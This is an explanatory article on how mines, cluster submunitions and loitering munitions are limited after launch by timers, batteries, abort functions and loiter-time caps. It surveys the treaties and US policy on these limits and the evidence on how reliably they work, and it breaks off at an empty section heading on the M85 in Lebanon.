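# Self-deactivation, abort functions and loiter-time limits on autonomous munitions

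## What are self-deactivation, abort functions and loiter-time limits?

Self-deactivation, abort functions and loiter-time limits restrict what a weapon can do after people have released it. A soldier may lay a mine and leave, or a crew may launch an armed aircraft that circles for hours before it dives. In both cases, people stop making decisions some time before the weapon explodes, and in the meantime it responds to whatever comes within range of its sensor. Engineers and governments have tried to shorten this period or limit what the weapon can do during it, using timers that blow up old mines, batteries that run flat, radio commands that call off a dive, or geographic boundaries outside which the weapon may not attack.

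*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) traces loitering munitions back to Israeli work in the 1980s, but their use in such large numbers is new. In its war with the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, Iran launched far more Shahed-136s than missiles, according to datasets cited by RUSI, a London defence think tank that classes the Shahed as a loitering munition.

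### The gap after the last human decision

A mine is the simplest case. Someone places it on, under or near the ground, and it explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. The person who laid it made the last decision, perhaps years earlier, and knew where it was but not when it would explode or who the victim would be.

The operator of a homing missile usually knows what it will hit. The flight takes seconds or minutes, and a seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, steers the last part. Some of these missiles lock on only after launch, so what they hit depends largely on what is in the seeker's view when it switches on. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses the term "acquisition basket" for this field of view. The department classes such a missile as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only their chosen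 target is in the basket.

A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that can circle an area before diving on a target. Its crew can launch it knowing what type of target it may hit, such as tanks or radars, but not where or when. The Israeli Harpy has an advertised endurance of nine hours. According to Bode and Watts, its crew sets an area and a band of radar frequencies, and the munition can then find a matching signal and dive on the source without further approval. Most newer models carry a camera and a two-way datalink, and their makers advertise that a person authorises each strike, but it is hard to verify how armies use them in combat.

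For the purposes of these limits, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Harpy fits that description, but an ordinary homing missile does not. The Department of Defense draws the line by how specific the operator's choice was. An operator who chooses a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, while one who specifies only a model of tank has left the selection to the weapon. Scharre and Sayler (2016) similarly note in *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control* that people program and launch the weapon, which selects targets only after that.

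These American definitions date from January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The terms need care in the meantime because people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous", as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out.

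### How a munition expires

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), a treaty on landmines and similar devices, sets out the agreed terms for munitions that destroy or disable themselves. Self-destruction means that a built-in mechanism automatically destroys the munition after a set time or event. Self-neutralization means that a built-in mechanism automatically makes the munition inoperable without destroying it, for instance by breaking the firing circuit. Self-deactivation means that the munition becomes inoperable because a component it needs, usually a battery, has irreversibly run out.

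Suppose an aircraft scatters a mine on 1 March. Its fuze runs on a battery, and an electronic timer should detonate the main charge on 15 March. A cracked solder joint keeps the timer's signal from reaching the detonator that day, so the mine doesn't explode. Nobody can see the failure from outside. The sensor still works, so a farmer who steps on the mine on 20 March will set it off. The battery keeps draining, and some time in June its voltage falls below what the detonator needs, so a footstep can no longer set off the mine. Because self-destruction failed in March, the mine remained as dangerous as on the day it landed for another three months, until it self-deactivated in June.

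The mine stayed live when its timer broke, whereas the battery disabled it just by running out. Self-neutralization has the same weakness as the timer, because it also depends on a mechanism working. This is why mines are fitted with both a timer and a battery that runs out, as the treaty requires for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery.

Relying only on the battery running out to disable a mine would have drawbacks. Temperature and manufacturing both affect how long the battery lasts, so the date is imprecise, and a purely mechanical pressure fuze has no battery to run out. The disabled mine also still contains explosive, and a clearance team has to treat it as live because it looks the same as a live one. Self-destruction removes the mine by exploding it, which would injure or kill anyone standing next to it even if the mechanism worked perfectly.

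The treaty does not cover anything that flies, and the American directive on autonomy expressly excludes mines. Lawyers and engineers have therefore worked on the same problem separately, using different terms. The terms for aircraft come mostly from pilots and manufacturers.

### Calling off an attack

An abort is an order, or an automatic decision, to stop an attack after launch. For example, an operator who has approved a strike on an armoured vehicle might see on the munition's video feed that a civilian is walking up to the vehicle, and press abort. If the munition is already on its approach, this is called a wave-off. The munition pulls up, and it may go back to circling and attack again. Israel Aerospace Industries advertises this sequence for the Harop, a camera-equipped successor to the Harpy.

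An abort can also happen without an operator monitoring the munition. If the crew switches off a radar while a Harpy is diving on its signal, the Harpy can automatically break off and return to its loitering pattern.

After a wave-off, the munition is still in the air with its warhead and remaining fuel, and the radar that went silent may attract it again as soon as the crew switches it back on. A recall goes further by ordering a launched weapon or aircraft to return or go to a safe place. Most loitering munitions never return, but operators can recover some unexploded. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2025* reported that Teledyne FLIR says it has convinced safety boards to let it arm, disarm and recover its small Rogue 1 munition.

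Lost-link behaviour is what the munition's software makes it do when it loses contact with the operator. It might circle until contact returns, fly to a safe place, destroy itself, or carry on and attack. Someone has to choose this behaviour before launch, without knowing the circumstances in which contact will be lost.

If a weapon needs approval for each attack, it should not attack when its link to the operator fails, because it has no approval. Other designs give the operator only a time-limited veto, which Bode and Watts include among the standard levels of human control. If the link to one of these weapons fails, the attack goes ahead unless the lost-link software stops it. A maker could truthfully describe both weapons as having an abort function. The Department of Defense's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons covers systems that let people step in and end an engagement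 "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but an abort button does not ensure that they can do so in time.

### Limits with and without a radio link

The most useful thing to know when judging any of these devices is whether it needs communication to work. Timers, batteries and fuel tanks do not, so they run out even without reception, under heavy jamming, or after the crew that launched the weapon is dead. They also cannot respond to events. A mine with a fifteen-day timer stays live for fifteen days even if the two sides sign a ceasefire on the second day.

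An abort order or a recall lets a person call off an attack after launch if new information reveals a problem. It works only if someone is paying attention, recognises the problem and gets the order through before impact, and an enemy can jam the signal. Jamming does not affect the limit that fuel places on loiter time.

Some limits are harder to classify. The Harpy's automatic abort needs no link to an operator, because the munition's seeker detects when the radar signal has stopped. A geographic boundary set in software needs no operator either, but it depends on a correct position, which often comes from satellite navigation that an enemy can jam or imitate. Fuel limits how long an aircraft can fly, but it doesn't determine where the aircraft comes down or whether its warhead is still live when it does.

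### Limits on time and limits on scope

Loiter time is how long a munition can search for a target, or how long it is allowed to. The two may differ greatly. A munition with fuel for nine hours may have a software limit of forty minutes, and if the software fails, the munition still has the fuel to fly past that limit.

Time limits, whether set by fuel, battery, timer or software, restrict how long a weapon can attack. Scope limits restrict the area, the types of target or the number of attacks. Commanders need both kinds. Bode and Watts quote an argument by Article 36, a British campaign group, that a larger area and a longer period of independent operation each make a weapon's behaviour less predictable, and so reduce human control. The setting also matters, because ten minutes over a crowded city may be more dangerous than ten hours over an empty stretch of sea.

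Limits on target type restrict the weapon to objects that match a profile in its software, such as a radar frequency or the outline of a tank, but the profile will also match objects that nobody had in mind. Bode and Watts draw on recommendations in earlier studies that operators understand everything that could fit the profile, including objects they do not mean to attack.

The engagement cap is the scope limit on how many attacks a weapon or group of weapons may make without new human approval. For a single mine or loitering munition the cap is always one, since the attack destroys the weapon, so people only have to choose a cap when they launch several at once. The Polish company WB Group claims that one operator can control ten of its Warmate munitions simultaneously, and the Turkish company STM has described tests aimed at swarms of up to twenty Kargu-2s. If twenty munitions with the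 same target profile circle the same district, a single false cue could lead all twenty to attack. With a cap of two, the other eighteen could not attack until a person approved it. To enforce such a cap, the munitions need some way to register one another's attacks, which usually requires a communication link between them. Launching only two munitions would set the same limit without a link.

### Provoked and misdirected attacks

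An autonomous munition can be dangerous even when it works as designed, as a hypothetical case shows. Countries A and B are in a tense standoff over a strip of border land. A has a radar-seeking munition circling above the strip for four hours, set to attack any air-defence radar of the type B uses. B's crews keep their radars off because they do not want a fight. Country C wants one, so its agents park a truck beside one of B's barracks inside the strip and switch on a transmitter that imitates B's radar. The munition detects the matching signal, dives, and kills some of B's soldiers.

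The munition attacked the kind of signal that A's crew had specified, within the area and hours they had set, and nothing malfunctioned. This is a provoked engagement, an attack that someone deliberately triggers by giving a weapon the stimulus it responds to. If there were no truck, and a navigation fault instead carried the munition twenty kilometres past the strip, where it dived on a radar at one of B's airfields, that would be a misdirected engagement, an attack on the wrong object or place through malfunction, interference or error. The two categories are not perfectly distinct. Someone who jams satellite navigation so that the munition drifts acts deliberately, but the attack that follows is misdirected because they supplied no target signal.

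The Department of Defense groups technical faults with enemy interference. Its definition of "failure" covers coding errors and malfunctions as well as jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys, and it calls any attack on something commanders did not mean to hit an "unintended engagement". This is sensible for a testing office, since all of these can kill the wrong people, but the remedies differ. Better engineering should reduce attacks caused by errors and malfunctions, but making a seeker more reliable also makes it respond more reliably to a good imitation of its target.

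The limits do constrain C. Its truck is useless after the four hours are up or a kilometre outside the strip. If the munition has a camera and a working link, an operator may see a truck where a radar should be and call off the attack. But C needs only one moment inside the window. If its agents also jam the link, only the engagement cap remains, and it determines whether one munition or several dive on the barracks.

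If B mistakes the strike for a deliberate attack by A and hits back, the result is catalytic escalation, in which a third party's act draws two other states into a conflict, or into a wider one. Hayes's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2018) traces the term's strategic use to American fears in the 1950s that a small nuclear power, meaning China, might set the United States and the Soviet Union on each other. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses "catalytic nuclear war" differently, to mean a state's resort to nuclear weapons when non-nuclear weapons threaten its existence or an ally's, with no third-party instigator.

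### How to judge a limit

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft American policy on autonomous weapons, examined their potential for catastrophic accidents in a 2016 report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous* highlighted the central quantity in his argument, the damage a weapon could do before a person can intervene. That measure suits a weapon with an operator and a kill switch. With a timer or a battery, nobody intervenes, so the measure must also include the damage that remains possible both when the limit works as designed and when it fails.

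The 1 March mine is dangerous for two weeks if its timer works and for about three months if it does not. Even with a working four-hour limit, the munition over the border strip can strike at any moment in those four hours, hitting anything in the strip that emits the right signal. If the limit exists only in software and the software fails, the munition remains dangerous until its fuel runs out. If the area boundary also fails, it could strike anywhere within its remaining range.

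## What do the rules on mines and submunitions require?

Rules requiring weapons to expire go back at least to 1907, when governments signed the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, usually called Hague Convention VIII. It covers mines that explode when a ship's hull touches them. The signatories accepted in the preamble that they could not yet ban such mines, and set out to protect peaceful shipping as far as possible.

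Under Article 1, an unanchored mine must become harmless no more than an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo once it has missed. These rules all deal with drifting explosives. A current can carry a loose mine into the path of neutral ships, and a spent torpedo that floats with a live warhead is just as dangerous. A mine still on its anchor stays where the navy put it, and the convention sets no fixed period for making it harmless. States only undertook to do their utmost to do so "within a limited time" and, if they stopped watching the mines, to notify shipowners of the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed.

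The one-hour limit for a drifting mine starts when control of it ends. The limits in the later land mine rules run from the day the mine is laid, even if soldiers then guard it for weeks. The rules on mines that break their moorings and torpedoes that miss set no time limit. They rely on a device that reacts to the event, so nobody has to estimate beforehand how long the weapon should stay live.

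In practice the convention had little legal force. Article 6 let states without suitable mines convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline, and under Article 7 the convention applied only if every country fighting in the war had joined it. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it did influence customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding. It also covers only contact mines, not modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise.

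### Timers, batteries and fences on land

The main rules for land mines are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, which defines self-destruction, self-neutralization and self-deactivation. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. People usually call it Amended Protocol II because it strengthened a protocol from 1980. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), it entered into force on 3 December 1998 and regulates mines without banning them.

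Article 2 also classifies mines by how they are delivered and what they target. A remotely delivered mine is delivered by artillery, rocket, mortar or aircraft, but a mine thrown less than 500 metres by a launcher on the ground does not count. An anti-personnel mine is "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near or touches it. Read loosely, "primarily" could let an army call a dual-purpose mine an anti-vehicle mine and avoid the stricter rules. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* reproduces declarations that more than a dozen states filed to prevent this reading. They say that "primarily" excludes only anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which react to tampering, from the anti-personnel category.

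Article 5 covers anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand. An army may use them without self-destruction and self-deactivation only inside an area that it has marked and fenced and that its personnel monitor. It must clear the mines before abandoning the area, unless another state's forces take over these duties. An army can therefore limit where the mines are instead of how long they stay active, but this works only while it holds the area. If enemy action forces it out, Article 5 suspends its duty to guard and clear the area, and the mines have no timer to disable them. The force that takes over must maintain the protections, but only "to the maximum extent feasible".

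Mines that throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees also have a temporary exemption. Soldiers may place them on or above the ground without a fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them is right beside them and keeps civilians away.

Fencing does not work for mines scattered by rocket behind enemy lines, so Article 6 does not offer it as an option for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. An army may use these mines only if they meet the self-destruction and self-deactivation standards in the Protocol's Technical Annex. It must also record the estimated area, the number and type of mines, when it laid them and when they should self-destruct. It must give civilians effective advance warning "unless circumstances do not permit", an exception that could cover most surprise deliveries.

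Under a separate rule in Article 3, if a mine deactivates itself when its battery runs out, its anti-handling device may not keep working afterwards. Otherwise, a mine that no longer explodes when stepped on could still kill the person removing it.

### One mine in a thousand

Paragraph 3 of the Technical Annex allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature so that, with both mechanisms together, no more than one activated mine in a thousand still functions after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside marked areas must meet the same standard.

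Suppose aircraft scatter 1,000 anti-personnel mines and all of them arm. At least 900 must self-destruct by day 30, and at most one may still work by day 120. If 100 fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable at least 99 of them.

The more reliably the mines self-destruct, the less reliable the backup has to be. If a fraction *f* of the mines fails to self-destruct, the backup may fail in at most 0.001/*f* of those mines. When *f* is 10%, the backup may fail in 1% of them. When *f* is 2%, 20 of every 1,000 mines remain, and the backup may fail in one of those 20, or 5%.

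The backup's failure rate has to hold among mines whose timers have failed, which is harder to establish than a rate for mines in general. For example, a fault that stops the timer could also reduce the current the circuit draws, so the battery would last longer in the mines that depend on it running out. A manufacturer that measured a 10% timer failure rate and a 1% battery failure rate in separate tests, and multiplied them to get one in a thousand, would then underestimate how many mines remain active.

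The Annex also sets no limit between the two dates, so all 100 leftover mines could remain live until just before day 120. The permitted exposure can be measured in mine-days, where one mine-day is one mine live for one day. If the 900 working timers all run for the full 30 days, those mines account for 27,000 mine-days. The 100 failures, live for 120 days each, account for 12,000. More than two thirds of the permitted exposure therefore comes from mines whose self-destruct mechanisms work.

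With a five-day timer, the 900 mines whose timers work would account for only 4,500 mine-days, while the 100 failures could still account for 12,000. A shorter timer therefore helps a great deal, but after a point most of the remaining danger comes from mines whose timers fail, and only a better mechanism or a shorter-lived battery reduces that danger.

These percentages do not limit how many mines an army may scatter, so if it scatters 100,000, up to 10,000 may remain live after day 30 and up to 100 after day 120. The standard covers design and construction but specifies no test method or sample size. It counts only mines that still "function as a mine", although clearance teams also have to find those that no longer work.

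On joining the Protocol, a state could declare that it would defer the standard for up to nine years for mines produced before the Protocol took effect. During that period, its remotely delivered anti-personnel mines had to either self-destruct or self-deactivate, but not both, and its other anti-personnel mines only had to self-deactivate. Without self-deactivation as a backup, the 100 mines in the example that failed to self-destruct could stay live indefinitely.

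China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine all took this option, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and Belarus deferred the rule for hand-laid mines. Hungary refused the grace period and declared that it would follow the standard even before the Protocol entered into force. States could count the nine years from 1998 or from the date the Protocol took effect for them. Counting from the later date, Russia's deferral was the last to end, in September 2014.

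### Why anti-vehicle mines have a weaker rule

For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, Article 6 requires a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup self-deactivation feature only "to the extent feasible". It sets no time limit in days and no maximum failure rate. The mine should stop working when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which the army placed it, a judgment that naturally falls to that army. For anti-vehicle mines laid by hand, the Protocol does not require self-destruction or self-deactivation, though the general duties to protect civilians and clear mines after the fighting still apply.

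CCW members spent several years trying to agree on stricter rules. According to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report on the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006), they were most divided over whether standard equipment should be able to detect the mines and how long the mines may stay live (their "active life").

The coordinator of the talks proposed three options. States could write both issues into the main text as binding law, move them to annexes that each state could accept or refuse, or treat them as voluntary best practice. The first option was vaguer about time than the second, because it required the mechanisms but left the figures in a voluntary annex. Under the second, the optional annex on active life made the figures binding on any state that accepted it. Those figures resembled the anti-personnel standard but allowed 45 days instead of 30 for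 self-destruction or self-neutralization. No more than 10% of mines could miss that deadline, and no more than one in a thousand could still function after 120 days. Mines in marked and protected areas were exempt.

Many delegations wanted binding rules. Others, which the report does not name, argued that anti-vehicle mines did limited humanitarian harm, so such rules could damage essential national defences for "merely marginal returns". The optional annexes were a compromise, but some delegations disliked a treaty that would give its members different obligations. One delegation wanted to replace the draft with a ban on using these mines outside a state's own territory.

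The talks required consensus, so the objectors could block a binding rule. The November 2006 review conference ended without a protocol on anti-vehicle mines, and the "to the extent feasible" rule stayed in place.

The draft did address one weakness of the 1996 standard in a voluntary annex, which asked states to show with 90% confidence that no more than 10% of the mines would fail to self-destruct or self-neutralize. A tester could show this by testing 22 mines without a failure, because a batch with a 10% failure rate would pass that test less than one time in ten. To show with the same confidence that no more than one mine in a thousand survives past day 120, a tester would need to test about 2,300 mines without a survivor. The draft attached no confidence level to the one-in-a-thousand limit, and a footnote left each state to assess reliability for itself.

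The experts also discussed what should set off an anti-vehicle mine, and the same annex graded sensors by how easily a person might trigger them by accident. Tripwires and break wires ranked worst, because the drafters saw no way to design them so that a pedestrian could not set them off. Vibration sensors could not locate their targets precisely and needed a second sensor. A pressure plate could require a minimum force spread over an area the size of a vehicle's track or wheel. Such limits on what can trigger a mine protect people on foot from the first day, before a timer has taken effect, but they don't protect people in civilian vehicles such as buses.

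### The exemption for sensor-fuzed submunitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in flight and releases smaller explosives called submunitions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans these weapons for its members. Article 2(2)(c) excludes some munitions from the definition if they meet five conditions together:

- The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
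- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each submunition has a design that lets it detect and engage a single target object.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The weapons that can qualify are sensor-fuzed anti-vehicle munitions. For instance, an artillery shell might release two submunitions above a column of tanks. Each scans the ground as it descends and fires at an object that matches its target profile. If it finds nothing, it should destroy itself, and if that fails, its battery should run out.

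Unlike the mine Protocol, the exemption sets no maximum failure rate and no time limit in days. It relies more on limiting how many submunitions can fail. If one submunition in ten failed to explode or self-destruct, a munition carrying nine would leave about one on the ground on average, while a rocket carrying 600 would leave 60. The convention prohibits that rocket even if each of its submunitions has a timer, however reliable.

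Some large military powers stayed outside the convention, and CCW members tried to write a separate agreement that might include them. The CCW Fourth Review Conference's *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011) would have let states keep several types of cluster munition produced since 1980, including ones whose submunitions had a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism. For submunitions developed later, states would only have had to "endeavour" to add self-deactivation. A state could also have deferred the ban on using and keeping other post-1980 types for eight years, then for four more, while still using them to defend its territory. The conference ended in November 2011 without adopting the draft.

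### Does a timer make a mine acceptable?

Some governments had wanted the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines completely. When its members could not agree, supporters of a ban negotiated their own treaty, the Ottawa Convention, which 122 countries signed in December 1997. Article 1, reprinted in National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, commits members "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Article 2 defines these mines by what sets them off and what they do to a person, regardless of how long they stay live, so even a mine that destroys itself after four hours is banned. The convention does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

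The United States never joined. Its officials distinguish "persistent" mines from "non-persistent" ones, which have both self-destruction and self-deactivation. In the memorandum that began the latest change in US policy, the Department of War (2025), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, argued that non-persistent mines "do not pose a long-term hazard". It also argued that mines slow an attacking force, protect the flanks of a defending one and steer the enemy into areas where other weapons can hit it, all with fewer soldiers.

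The argument about long-term harm has some merit. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that Landmine Monitor, the annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half to 1,602, which the survey's co-author Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan attributed to civilians returning after the war. A mine that destroyed itself a month after it landed could not have hurt these returning civilians. But the totals include other leftover explosives and do not show how many of the mines had timers, so they cannot be used to measure how much harm timers have prevented.

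The argument is much weaker for the days when the mine is supposed to be live. A timer doesn't change what sets off the mine, so during the first week it kills a child who steps on it just as it would a soldier. The conclusion also depends on what an army would do otherwise. Timers save lives if it would have laid mines with no time limit, but allowing mines with timers adds casualties if it would have laid none, either because of the Ottawa ban or because it had other weapons.

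Reliability is disputed too. In 2020 Pentagon officials cited a 6 in 1 million chance that an American anti-personnel mine would still be active after its set period, according to The Washington Times (2020). That would be more than 160 times lower than the Technical Annex's limit for day 120. Ordnance experts have long warned of high failure rates in non-persistent mines, according to a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald, *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

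Some critics object even to mines that work as designed. Patrick Leahy, a former senator who wrote American legislation against exporting anti-personnel mines, told the Post that the new policy "invites other nations to do the same". Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association also rejected the military case, arguing that the United States faces no threat against which landmines are useful on balance. A total ban is easier to verify, because any stock of anti-personnel mines an inspector finds is a violation, whereas a rule that allows timers requires testing whether they work.

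### The American reversal and the withdrawals from Ottawa

American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with almost every recent president. The Obama administration barred their use outside the Korean Peninsula. The Trump administration cancelled that restriction in 2020, saying it could put American troops at a severe disadvantage. Joe Biden restored it in June 2022. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that he then approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine in November 2024. These mines were non-persistent, and according to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, the shipment ended a 32-year pause in American exports.

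Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, signed the memorandum cancelling Biden's policy on 2 December 2025, and the Washington Post made it public on 19 December. The memorandum removed the geographic limits and gave combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run American operations in each region, authority to approve the use of non-persistent mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". It also set interim rules to apply until Hegseth signed a permanent policy, and ordered officials to recommend one within 90 days.

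These interim rules set stricter time limits than Amended Protocol II. The Department of War will use only mines that have both mechanisms and are designed to self-destruct in 30 days or less. This applies to anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, whether laid by hand or scattered from the air, so American forces may not use a fence instead of a timer. The rules set no maximum failure rate of their own, but they require the armed services to check the reliability of the mechanisms in stored mines. They also encourage the services to explore systems that troops can switch on remotely when a threat appears and switch off when it subsides.

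Five European countries went further and left the Ottawa Convention altogether. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025 (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Finland and Poland followed in early 2026, with Poland's withdrawal taking effect last, on 20 February (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). All five are next to or near Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines widely in Ukraine. Three other states joined over roughly the same period, and ABC News put the membership at 162 in November 2026.

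Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. The text has no provision for suspension, and a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal. At a meeting in Geneva that December, the other members rejected the suspension and affirmed that Ukraine's obligations continued.

The five countries that left the Ottawa Convention remain parties to Amended Protocol II, as do Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The Protocol's rules on timers and fences now matter more to the five, because the Ottawa Convention had banned their anti-personnel mines altogether. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing landmines again. Any anti-personnel mines they scatter by rocket or aircraft will need a timer and a backup, but those they lay by hand along a fenced and guarded border will need neither.

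## How reliably do self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms work?

Amended Protocol II allows one anti-personnel mine in a thousand to remain active after 120 days. The Pentagon has long reported that its own mines do far better in tests. But clearance teams in Kuwait after 1991 and Lebanon after 2006 found many more leftover munitions than test results predicted. Part of the gap exists because testers and clearance teams counted different things, but the mechanisms also fail in ways that often don't show up on a test range.

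### How the mechanisms work and fail

A scattered American mine self-destructs on an electronic timer. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress on mines in the 1991 Gulf War, quotes the Army's description of how this works. At launch the mine must receive two arming signals. One is usually physical, such as the spin of the shell carrying it, and the other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct clock. After a delay that lets the mine come to rest, its circuit tests itself, and about one mine in 200 fails this test and explodes at once. The others stay active until something sets them off or they self-destruct. Most American systems have settings of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The mines self-destruct between 80% and 100% of the way through the set time, so mines set for 4 hours start exploding after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

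A cracked joint or a failed chip can stop the timer. Moisture can short the firing circuit, and a faulty detonator may not fire even when it receives a sufficient pulse of current. If the mine never receives both arming signals, it remains on the ground as an unarmed dud, a munition that has failed to explode as intended.

Many submunitions instead use a pyrotechnic delay, a small column of slow-burning powder that needs no electricity. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes the delay in the M85, an Israeli bomblet weighing about 300 grams. An artillery shell releases 49 of them at a time. The shell's spin frees a locking pin in each bomblet, and a ribbon unfurls and unscrews the striker. A slide then moves into the armed position, driving a pin into the powder and lighting it. The bomblet should explode when it hits the ground. If it does not, the powder should set off the detonator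 15 seconds after ignition, usually 5 to 7 seconds after landing.

The powder in the self-destruct device can go out early, and it deteriorates with age. Often it never lights because something has stopped the slide. Bomblets can crimp one another's fuzes as they leave the shell, collide in the air or lose their ribbons. King and colleagues count at least 20 faults that can occur before either the impact fuze or the self-destruct device is ready to work.

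Self-deactivating munitions often use a reserve battery, which keeps its electrolyte away from its electrodes until the shock of launch brings them together. The battery therefore loses little charge in storage, and its working life starts at launch. According to the Pentagon's mine office, the batteries in American self-destructing mines run down within 90 to 120 days. A mine never arms if its battery fails to activate, and it stays live too long if the battery drains more slowly than the designers expected.

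### Backups that share parts with the main mechanism

If the timer fails in 2% of mines and the battery independently lasts too long in 2%, both faults occur in only 0.04% of mines. If another 0.5% have a single defect that both stops the timer and keeps the battery from draining, the combined failure rate rises to about 0.54%, more than 13 times as high. Improving the timer alone or the battery alone would barely reduce that rate.

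The M85's impact fuze and self-destruct device share an arming sequence and a detonator. If the slide jams or the detonator is faulty, neither can work. The self-destruct device's powder delay helps only when the bomblet has armed properly but landed too softly to drive the striker into the detonator, as can happen in mud or bushes.

When one battery powers a mine's timer, sensor and detonator, a dead battery stops the timer but also disables the mine. A weak battery is more dangerous. Cold lowers a battery's voltage but also slows its loss of charge, so a mine in frozen ground might fail to fire its detonator on the day it should self-destruct, then become dangerous again in spring with much of its charge left.

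### The American test record

The Pentagon bases its reliability claims on tests at a proving ground. According to GAO, it tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines there over 14 years, and no live mine remained afterwards. The Pentagon's mine office put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99% and of self-deactivation at more than 99.999%.

This shows with 95% confidence that, on that proving ground, fewer than about one in 22,000 mines stays live. The evidence about the batteries is much weaker. If self-destruction works 99.99% of the time, only about seven of the 67,000 mines would have needed the backup. Unless the office also tested the batteries separately, it had very few chances to see whether they disabled a mine whose timer had failed.

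Other American sources report higher failure rates. The Army's 1998 field manual says that 2% to 5% of scattered mines fail to self-destruct, at least 200 times the mine office's rate. An Army study in 2000 found dud rates above 7% for the RAAM, an artillery-fired antitank mine, with a short-duration fuze and above 10% with a long-duration one. In a test of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed, although the testers classed only one as a dud that could still explode. The Army also suspended use of a small munition called the SLAM because it did not explode at the selected time, and warned soldiers never to approach one that had armed. The Pentagon told GAO that all American mines had used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design since 1970, so a weakness in one model could well affect others.

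### What clearance teams found in Kuwait

American forces reported scattering about 118,000 self-destructing mines during the Gulf War. Almost all were Gators, which aircraft drop in cluster bombs. At the mine office's failure rate, about 12 of the 118,000 should have failed to self-destruct. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), an American contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, recorded 1,977 duds.

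The Pentagon called these data unreliable. CMS had recorded 746 RAAMs, for example, although American forces reported firing only 432. GAO could not resolve that discrepancy, but noted that the Pentagon had offered no alternative figures and had used the CMS data in its own study of clearance costs. The Pentagon's project manager for mines had also visited the operation and judged its methods and records thorough. Kuwait paid CMS for the area it cleared, so the company had no financial reason to inflate the count.

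Counting only the Gators avoids the dispute over RAAMs. CMS found 1,046 Gators in a single sector, or 0.9% of the 116,770 that American aircraft dropped in the whole war. That percentage is 90 times the claimed failure rate.

Some or all of the 1,046 duds CMS found may never have armed, in which case their timers did not fail. FCNL cites GAO for a failure rate 150 times higher than the Pentagon's, but that comparison counts every dud as a mine that armed and then failed to self-destruct. In tests of the Gator, 3% of the antitank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing never armed. Even at the lower rate, about 3,500 of the Gators dropped in the war would have been unarmed duds, more than CMS found. The mine office's figure could therefore be right for mines that arm and still badly understate how many remain on the ground.

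Clearance teams cannot treat these leftover mines as harmless. Former CMS employees told GAO they had seen what they believed were Gators explode without an apparent trigger more than a year after the war, long after the batteries should have died. They suspected that desert heat set them off. In one American test, an antitank mine did not explode when the testers triggered it, but activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

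A timer also gives little protection to people who do not know when it started. American disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching Gator duds, the longest timer setting plus a 50% margin. But according to an Army report, the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them. During the ground offensive, American units drove through minefields they had not known about.

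### The M85 in Lebanon

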